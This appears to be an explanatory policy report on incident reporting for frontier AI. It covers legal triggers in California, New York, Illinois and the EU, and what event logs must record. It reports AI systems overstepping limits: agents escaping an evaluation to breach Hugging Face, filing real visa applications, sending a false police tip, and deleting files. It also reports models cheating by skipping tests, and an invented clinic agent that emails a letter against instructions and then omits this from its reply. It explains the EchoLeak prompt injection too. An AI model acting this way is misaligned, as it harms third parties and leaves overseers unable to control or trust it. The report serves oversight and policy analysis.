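# Incident reporting for frontier AI systems using de-identified event and deployment logs

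## What an AI incident report is and why developers' logs matter

An AI incident report is an account, sent to an outside body, of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The sender may be the system's developer, a business that uses it or a member of the public. The recipient may be a regulator, another government agency, an industry group or a public database. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes mandatory reports, which the law requires of organisations, from voluntary reports under published guidelines and citizen reports by the public and watchdog groups. Aviation, health care and heavy industry have long had incident reporting systems, but AI incidents are complicated by the fact that most of the records an investigator would want are on the servers of the company that runs the model.

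### Incident, hazard and near miss

The usual starting point is a pair of definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They list four kinds:

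- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Under this definition, harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial loss. "Use" includes deliberate misuse. A developer that trains a model on somebody else's proprietary material could cause an incident before anyone deploys the model.

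The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. This definition covers near misses, which are events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It also covers dangerous flaws in a system's design that have not yet produced any event.

Other bodies define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection edited by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, counts "near harm" events as incidents, according to the comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Legislators have mostly avoided the general term and defined narrower categories, each with its own threshold. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. If one faulty model fails in the same way for a thousand customers, that could be one incident or a thousand.

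### What goes on inside an agent

A small example comes from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a public database that software compiles from news articles. According to a November 2026 entry, a law professor at the University of Chicago gave Anthropic's model Claude a routine editing task, and Claude deleted a year's worth of his lecture notes. The files turned out to be recoverable. The monitor still classes the event as an incident because the loss did happen, though it could fairly be called a near miss.

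A prompt is the request a user types. The developer, or a business that builds on the model, often adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions for every conversation. A model becomes an agent when it can go beyond producing text and carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a code environment. A tool call is output that names a tool and an action, such as deleting a particular folder.

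The ordinary software around the model, called the scaffolding, executes the tool calls that the model generates. It also combines the system prompt, the user's prompt and the results of earlier steps into one input for the model, and may filter the model's inputs and outputs. Many models also produce working text before they give an answer or take an action, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The event log records the whole process in time order, including inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors.

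With the log of the professor's session, an investigator could test whether the model misread the request, the scaffolding passed on an incomplete list of files, or the agent had access to folders the task didn't require. Each fault would show up in a different part of the log and need a different repair. An investigator couldn't tell which fault occurred from the monitor's entry, which is a machine-written summary of press coverage.

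*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes like these into system factors (training, system prompts, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors, defined as observable flaws in how an agent handled its inputs and chose its actions. Reasoning traces help most with cognitive errors. In one OpenAI evaluation, for example, the trace contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so an investigator has to check a trace against the tool calls.

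### From detection to lessons

A report begins when a person or monitoring software notices a problem. Developers run automated classifiers on inputs and outputs in real time, apply slower, more thorough checks to whatever the classifiers flag, and periodically review stored logs. People still catch many problems that the software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the cases. Production incidents are breakdowns of a running service, so the share could be quite different for harms to people. Monitoring probably catches a smaller share of those harms, since much of the harm happens where the provider can't observe it.

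At this stage the evidence is scattered:

- The user knows what they asked for and what they got.
- The deploying business has customer complaints and the records of its own application.
- An affected third party, such as the owner of a website that an agent broke into, has its own server records and may not know that an AI system was involved.
- The developer may hold a complete log of the event without knowing that anything went wrong.

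The internal investigation has to match the user's report to the developer's logs. For example, a user who sends feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets OpenAI's staff find the matching log. The developer adds material that no one else has, including reasoning traces and the history of changes to the model and its scaffolding. It will often lack details about the user's setup, such as which accounts the user let the agent access or what software was on their machine. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to provide these details voluntarily.

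Even a developer with full access to its records may be unable to establish what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records, but it could only hypothesize that several changes that had each looked beneficial caused the problem in combination.

The next step is to notify an authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes this step from two related activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It uses "incident reporting" for a formal, one-way notification from a company to an authority once an event meets defined criteria. "Incident response" is the work of containing an event in real time, and "information sharing" is a continuing exchange among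 many parties.

At first, the authority has only the reporting company's written account. The Forum warns that if a deadline assumes a finished root-cause analysis, companies will file premature and unreliable reports. That is a fair point about first notices, and it makes the follow-up more important, because the authority can then ask for the logs behind the account. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the report itself include a redacted log, and that developers and deploying businesses keep the complete version for investigators who request it. Users and third parties may also have to supply their own records during the follow-up.

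Finally, incident reports can offer lessons to others, though these reach fewer people than one might hope. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but so far they share it only with each other, not with businesses that deploy their models or people harmed by an agent. Dixon and Frase argue for an independent board, modelled on those in transport, to investigate the root causes of major incidents and publish safety recommendations. Developers have little incentive to publish such findings unprompted.

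### What reports are for

People want incident reports for at least four reasons, and the data they need differ a good deal.

| Purpose | What the recipient needs | What the recipient can do without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning others | The product, the type of failure, what to do now | The full cause; anything about individual users |
| Finding causes | Detailed logs of one event, the exact model version, records of tools and scaffolding | Comparability with other events |
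| Counting trends | A few fields that every reporter fills in the same way, plus a measure of how much people use the system | Prompts and reasoning traces |
| Enforcement | Who was responsible, what they knew and when, evidence that survives a challenge | Technical detail with no bearing on the breach |

A form that works well for counting incidents can be nearly useless for finding their causes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 candidate criteria from existing schemes to 29, seven of them mandatory, so that anyone can file a report and countries can compare the results. It acknowledges that policymakers may need further guidelines to get information about causes from those with privileged access, which in practice means developers and the businesses that deploy their systems.

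Enforcement and learning also conflict, because companies share less when they expect to be penalized for it. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that mandatory reporting should have precise, limited triggers, and that near misses and weak signals should go through voluntary channels. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in that conclusion. In health care, however, Dixon and Frase found that relying on voluntary reporting left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Designers of any reporting scheme therefore have to decide its purpose early. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the policy goal first among its seven design dimensions, before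 who reports, what they report and whether the law compels them.

### Why public databases cannot establish causes

The best-known public collections of AI incidents use information from outside the companies that develop the systems. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies on members of the public to submit media reports, which editors review and index. By September 2023, it had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents.

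The OECD's monitor is larger and more automated, with about 18,935 entries in November 2026. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure in use since November 2024. A commercial service groups news articles into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and another model generates a summary and labels for each event from three articles about it. The OECD does not independently verify the articles and acknowledges that the collection probably includes only a subset of the incidents and hazards that occur.

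New articles are added to an entry for only four days after the event, and the OECD expects later coverage to be misfiled as a separate event. This is sensible for tracking news but bad for finding causes, because a developer that takes a month to investigate will publish its findings long after the four days have passed.

The monitor's categories are also loose. Recent entries include job cuts at the airline Qantas (an incident) and Norway's limits on new data centres (a hazard). Neither involves a technical failure of an AI system. A rise in the total could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more journalists covering it. The OECD acknowledges this by labelling the monitor a tracker of "media discourse". Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses shares of press coverage across 14 themes.

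Editors have tried to infer causes from public material. The AI Incident Database has a classification scheme for technical causes in which annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". A chatbot that insulted minorities, for example, received the label "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues observe that fuller information could point to a more specific cause, such as the instructions the developer gave its human raters. They also cite two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A coarse scheme would classify both as collisions with the same technical cause. The facts that distinguish such cases are in logs that the databases never receive, so better categories would not fix this.

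### EchoLeak

Official advisories have the same gap. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. By hiding instructions in material that Copilot read, an outsider could obtain confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. If nobody had used it against a real customer by then, it was a hazard in the OECD's terms, and a serious one.

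The public record is short. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has a one-sentence description, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, a category (command injection) and a product name with no version number. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the record that Microsoft supplied, has the broader category of injection and a tag for services that run exclusively on the vendor's side. Independent researchers can work out what a patch changed by comparing the old and new copies of software that customers install, but they have no copies of a hosted service to compare.

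This is about enough for a warning, since customers mainly need to know whether they must act. Microsoft told them in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* that they did not need to act on a later Copilot flaw.

The public material on EchoLeak falls well short of explaining the incident. Ezell and colleagues could conclude from it that the scaffolding had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but the scaffolding's design is not public. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. Clearer marking of untrusted text should help in the first case but may do little in the second. To determine which happened, investigators would need the log of Copilot's inputs and outputs, the reasoning trace, and the change history of Microsoft's defences before and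 after the patch. The change history would also let them judge whether the patch had fixed the whole weakness or only blocked the reported way of exploiting it.

The log and the trace also contain the private material. In an attack of this kind, the input includes somebody's correspondence, and if the attack succeeds, the output contains the confidential data. Everyday logs are almost as sensitive, because people type medical questions, passwords and unfinished business plans into these systems, and a reasoning trace can repeat any of it.

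The central difficulty of incident reporting for AI is that the records that best explain an incident also contain what users typed. Redaction works when the private passages are separate from the cause of the incident, but when an agent has misread a request, the wording of the request is the evidence, and redacting it to protect the user may also remove the explanation.

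## Which events must be reported, and how soon

Anthropic almost certainly had no legal duty to report the deletion of the professor's lecture notes. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed reporting laws for the most capable models, but these laws require reports only for far more serious events, most of which involve death, injury or very large losses. In the three states, a developer can also satisfy the law with a very short report.

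### What triggers a report in the American states

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are modeled on *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) and share much of its wording. Both take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws apply to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but everyone the laws cover must report incidents, regardless of revenue.

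The reportable event is a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in nearly identical words. Any of the following counts:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
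- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

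Under these definitions, none of the three laws requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody gets hurt, even though the thief could now run the model without safeguards. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. They also point out that if a law covers only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government will mostly receive reports of events it would have heard of anyway.

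### The European duty

The European threshold is lower. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

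- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death can therefore be enough to require a report, whereas the catastrophic-risk trigger in the American laws requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

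Article 55 requires providers to report without undue delay but doesn't set a deadline in days. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds the detail in Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter. Companies can sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, began a year later.

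The contents and deadlines in the table's last row come from a summary of Commitment 9 in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Required contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Date; why the event qualifies; a short, plain description; whether it involved internal use of a model |
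| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | The same four items |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Date, reasons and description; the reporting form adds internal use |
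| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 | Serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days depending on severity; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions, root cause |

All three states also require faster reporting in emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

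Article 73 of the AI Act is a separate duty from Article 55, though people often confuse the two. It covers high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or biometric identification, rather than the general-purpose models underneath them. The European Commission (2025) says its draft guidance on Article 73 does not deal with the Article 55 duty. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

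### How much a report has to contain

A state report could consist of a date and a few sentences. The laws do not require the developer to attach a log, name the model version or say what caused the event. If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report but does not have to.

Commitment 9 comes much closer to what an investigator would need. It includes a chain of events and a root-cause analysis, and the staged schedule gives the company time to produce them. The schedule also partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that a single early deadline leads to unreliable reports, because a company can send what it knows within days and correct it every four weeks.

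How soon a report arrives also depends on when the clock starts. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, the clock can start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, even if it has not formally concluded that one did. Illinois uses the same test. The test should make it harder for a company to delay a report by leaving its internal review unfinished, although companies and regulators can still disagree about when a belief became reasonable.

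Outsiders will see little of what developers file. California, New York and Illinois exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. If only a few incidents qualify each year, the states may have almost nothing they can publish without identifying a company.

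Penalties are modest for companies of this size. In New York, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer must report but cannot be fined under that clause for failing to do so.

Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. An agency could learn about troubling behaviour this way even when no incident meets the threshold. Arnold and Llerena argue that duties of this kind are weak if the law sets no minimum standard for a risk assessment, because a company can then reduce what it has to disclose by assessing less.

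### The federal position in the United States

No general US federal statute requires AI developers to report dangerous model behaviour. The news outlet CNA surveyed American law on 16 September 2026 and found only reporting duties written for other purposes. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, and some federal rules cover industries such as health care and finance. An alarming result in a developer's own tests may trigger none of these duties if it exposes no personal data and causes investors no loss.

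Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require a report within 72 hours and has a much broader trigger than the state laws. Unauthorized access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model against its developer would each be reportable even if no harm was shown. The bill would also replace the states' incident reporting rules. But like the state laws, it requires little in the report itself and gives the agency no power to demand documents. At the time of CNA's survey, neither this bill nor any other had created a general duty to report.

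The federal steps that followed in October came from the executive branch. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that they began after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live State Department website during testing. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, the War Department's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The disclosure demand has political weight, but it is not backed by a general reporting statute.

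On 16 October 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), they define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence) as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become such an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

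The definition doesn't require death, injury or financial loss, so an agent that breaks out of a test environment and does nothing further could qualify. The practices also distinguish control incidents, which the AI system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that hacks another company causes both kinds of incident.

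The agencies count an action as a control incident only if it was "uninstructed". They treat an action as instructed if the operator or "any adversarial source" directed it, which includes an attacker who hides commands in material that the agent reads. On that reading, an attack using the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot would not have counted as a control incident, since the commands would have come from an outsider. The distinction is useful because defences against attackers differ from defences against an agent that exceeds its task unprompted. But the outcome of an event often doesn't show whether an attacker directed the agent. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, an investigator would need the log of everything the agent had read to find out whether it was following hidden commands.

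The agencies ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties first and then to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The breach is the best test of the reporting laws so far, because it was serious and harmed an outside company but injured nobody.

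Only California's law could be tested. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

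The wording of the statute makes that conclusion unsurprising. Three of the triggers require actual harm, either bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which left only the trigger for deception. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions one at a time and found doubt at each:

- Deception: the agents bypassed restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them, which may count as deceiving the developer. They may also have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything.
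- The evaluation exception: OpenAI designed the test to measure offensive cyber skills in a closed environment. It does not seem to have designed the test to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so the exception probably doesn't apply.
- Increased catastrophic risk: this is the hardest condition to meet, in their view, because an event with limited financial harm and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

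A regulator could still argue that an event demonstrates increased risk, even when the damage is small, if it resembles the catastrophic conduct listed in the statute. That list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did something close to both. But a company could easily dispute that argument because of the word "materially", and someone has to settle the question before the deadline passes.

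Arnold and Llerena object more generally that the trigger is circular, because authorities would need the detailed facts a report is supposed to provide in order to decide whether an agent deceived its developer or whether an event shows increased risk. Under SB 53, the company holding those facts first decides whether to report the event.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI, but companies may notify as a precaution, so this doesn't show that it was required to. The model rules apply to models released from 2 August 2025, and the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Arnold and Llerena name one of the two models involved in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describe the other only as a powerful unreleased model. If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the European market, the duty to report could plausibly cover a serious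 incident involving it, even one that began inside the company. It is less clear whether the duty would cover the unreleased model. A regulator could argue that an agent active on another company's servers is no longer part of a laboratory test, but the developer could reasonably reply that the model had never reached the market.

Any dispute would have had less practical effect because the breach happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. GovAI recommends that reporting regimes cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Adopting this recommendation would remove the doubt about whether such incidents are covered in future cases.

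The breach would have been a control incident on almost any reading of the October definitions, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed and defeated the controls meant to confine them. The FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control trigger would probably cover it too, if escaping a test environment counts as loss of control.

### Occurrence, detection and notification

Hoefer observes that a reporting deadline involves at least three clocks, which start when an incident occurs, when the developer detects it, and when the developer notifies someone. People often confuse these clocks when they argue publicly about late reports.

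The clearest example is a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia Police Department. According to Hoefer, the model submitted the tip in July 2026, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. The police criticized a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Nearly all of that delay came before detection, and Anthropic then took between a few days and two weeks to tell the police.

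The tip injured nobody, so it was well below the state thresholds. If a reportable incident had followed the same timetable, the company would probably have met California's 15-day deadline but might have missed the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. The two months before detection would not have counted against it in any of the three states, because the deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline even if its incidents go unnoticed for months.

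The visa applications show why any account of a delay should include the date of detection. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October, about five months after the earliest filings. Without the date of detection, we can't tell whether Anthropic was slow to notice the filings or slow to disclose them. If it was slow to notice, the remedy is better monitoring of test runs, and a shorter legal deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure.

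Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, but the source was not publicly identified until 21 July, when OpenAI said its models were responsible. During such an interval, the victim does not know whose model was involved, and the developer may have a log of the attack without recognizing it as one. If a reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, it does not begin until someone connects the log to the attack. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to its operator, which would shorten this delay.

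The state laws do little to expose such delays, because they require developers to report the date of the incident but not the date they discovered it. An agency that receives only the required information cannot tell whether the developer met the deadline or how long the event went undetected.

Commitment 9 does more to help detect incidents. Signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and must give users, downstream developers and third parties a clear way to report them. A police department could then report a strange tip, but only if it suspected that an AI model had written it.

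The state laws also impose no general duty to tell the people or organisations affected. Companies report to state agencies, and in emergencies to a suitable authority. Under the voluntary federal practices, companies should notify any party whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target.

### Whether near misses should be mandatory

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. Its main evidence is that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but those laws did not reliably make the incidents public.

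Serious accidents are rare, and each one shows only one way a system can fail. The argument for also reporting near misses is that they are more common, so a collection of them can show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures. An agent that escapes a test environment and finds nothing of value outside may have used the same weakness as one that goes on to break into a company. A law that requires reports only when harm occurs would not cover the first escape.

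The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels, and its concern about mandatory reporting is reasonable. Engineers may share an odd result with counterparts at other companies the same day if doing so has no legal consequences, but if the result might trigger a 72-hour reporting deadline, they will probably ask a lawyer first, who may advise them to write down as little as possible.

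If every attempt to get round a restriction counted as a near miss, an agency could also receive more reports than its staff could read, and the important ones would be easy to overlook. Arnold and Llerena cite a report in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

But voluntary reporting gives companies a reason to stay silent because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, those that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Anthropic voluntarily reported the visa applications to the government, and the episode led to a White House demand directed at the whole industry. A competitor with similar failures might reasonably conclude that silence was safer. A mandatory rule reduces that disadvantage by requiring every company to disclose, provided that the authorities can catch those that don't.

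Much of the disagreement is about how else a government or a claimant can use a report. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what the engineers knew at the time, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. There is a precedent in American aviation, where people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss are usually protected from discipline. The European Commission has taken a smaller step for high-risk systems by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that principle will hold in practice.

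The aviation example partly supports the Forum, since those reports are voluntary. It also suggests that reporting depends heavily on protecting those who report, and most of the AI laws offer little protection. The three states exempt reports from public records requests, but that does not stop a regulator from using a report against the company that filed it.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring only a brief notice for a broad category of events, perhaps as part of a periodic report with the details aggregated or anonymized, and imposing heavier disclosure duties for the narrow categories in today's laws. This seems a better compromise than letting companies decide whether to report each near miss. It would limit the work each report takes and give engineers time to contain a problem before they write about it. It would not remove companies' fear of liability, so it would work best alongside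 a safe harbour.

Neither side has much evidence from AI itself, because none of the laws in the table has a near-miss duty broad enough to show whether such a duty would reduce voluntary sharing. But triggers can be precise, as the Forum demands, without a harm threshold. "An agent gained access to a third party's computer system without authorization" is at least as precise as "loss of control", and a developer could report it before anyone knew how much damage the agent had done. The federal definition of a near miss suits a voluntary channel better, since two honest engineers could easily disagree about whether a failed escape created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk.

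## What an event log must record to reconstruct an incident

A reporting law is of little use if the developer has no usable record of the event. An agent produces much of that record as it runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop around a growing list of messages. The list begins with the user's request and the system prompt, which can include saved memories and descriptions of the available tools. The scaffolding adds each model output and tool result to the list and passes it back to the model, until the task is complete or the agent reaches a step limit.

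Users may see only some of these messages, so a screenshot of the conversation is a poor substitute for the list. The list is also an incomplete log, because filters and retries run in the scaffolding and may leave no trace in what the model receives.

### The clinic letter

In an invented example, a clinic manager asks an AI agent to draft a letter to an insurer about a patient, but not to send it. The drafting tool fails, and the agent emails the letter. The log might contain the seven records below, which all also have the session code c-4471 and the agent code a-1.

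| No. | Time | Event | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:14:02 | User prompt, passed to the model unchanged | "Draft a letter asking the insurer to cover a second knee operation for Ruth Ellery, born 12 May 1961, policy 20931. Don't send it, I want to check it first." |
| 2 | 09:14:06 | Tool call: open_patient_file | Ruth Ellery. Result: surgeon's notes; insurer's address, claims@insurer.example |
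| 3 | 09:14:49 | Tool call: save_draft | 212-word letter to claims@insurer.example. Result: error, drafts unavailable |
| 4 | 09:14:52 | Reasoning trace | "Drafts are unavailable. The insurer needs this letter to approve the operation, so I'll email it." |
| 5 | 09:14:53 | Mail filter | Checked the proposed email. Allowed: recipient on file |
| 6 | 09:14:54 | Tool call: send_email | Same 212-word letter, same address. Result: accepted for delivery |
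| 7 | 09:14:57 | Reply to user | "The letter to the insurer is ready." |

The manager's request was clear and reached the model, which rules out a vague prompt or a transmission fault. The agent began correctly by trying to save a draft. The drafting tool's failure triggered what followed but doesn't explain it, since the agent could have put the letter in its reply or reported the error. Instead it emailed the letter, and the reason it gave in the trace was that the insurer needed it. The mail filter was the last chance to stop the email, but it checked only whether the clinic knew the recipient. The agent's final reply doesn't mention that it sent the letter, so the manager might not find out until the insurer answers.

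The clinic's supplier could make the drafting tool more reliable, require a person to approve every outgoing email, or train the model to stop when it can't do a task as instructed. Requiring approval looks like the best first fix, because it would work whatever had gone wrong earlier.

The log leaves open whether the model lost track of the instruction not to send or produced the email despite it. The trace doesn't mention the instruction, and the seven records fit either account.

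None of the American state laws would require a report of this event. It could still be a control incident under the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 if one letter counts as a "significant" action. According to the National Law Review, those practices give unauthorized communications with external parties as an example of a control incident.

### Matching records to causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's three types of cause form a chain. System factors, such as training and scaffolding, stay the same from one use to the next, while contextual factors, such as the task and the tools, belong to the occasion. Cognitive errors arise from both and are closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four kinds, which they illustrate with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website:

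- Observation: the assistant overlooks a payment route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding: it misreads what a subscription is, and so doesn't recognize that customers need recurring bills.
- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available.
- Action execution: it chooses a sound plan but leaves out the error handling.

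Ezell and colleagues use these labels without claiming that agents think as people do. In the clinic case, it is unclear whether the agent made an observation error (it didn't take the instruction into account) or a decision-making error (it prioritized another goal).

Ezell and colleagues also set out which kinds of information can be used to test for which causes. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the clinic letter.

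| Information | Causes it helps to test | Question about the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | System | Did standing instructions tell the agent to complete every task? |
| User prompt | Contextual | Did the manager ask only for a draft? |
| Retrieved content | Contextual | Did the patient's file contain anything resembling an order to send? |
| Scaffolding records, including filter decisions | System | What did the mail filter check? |
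| Tool details, state and errors | Contextual | Why did the drafting tool fail, and had it saved anything? |
| Reasoning trace | All three | What reason did the model write down before sending? |
| Responses and actions | All three | What did the agent do after the error? |
| Timestamps and identifiers | All three | Do these records belong together, and in what order? |

The scheme is a useful checklist, but it links user prompts only to contextual factors, which seems too narrow. Emailing the letter was an error only because the manager had said not to. Working around a broken tool to deliver the letter would look like good service to an investigator who had the trace and the tool calls but not the prompt.

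System factors are hard to establish from any single log. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. These conversations had the system prompt in common, and each user's own prompt would have been irrelevant to the cause. Similarly, if agents at many clinics sent letters whenever drafting failed, an investigator would first suspect the training or the scaffolding, but if it happened at only one clinic, they would start with that clinic's own setup.

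### What each record has to contain

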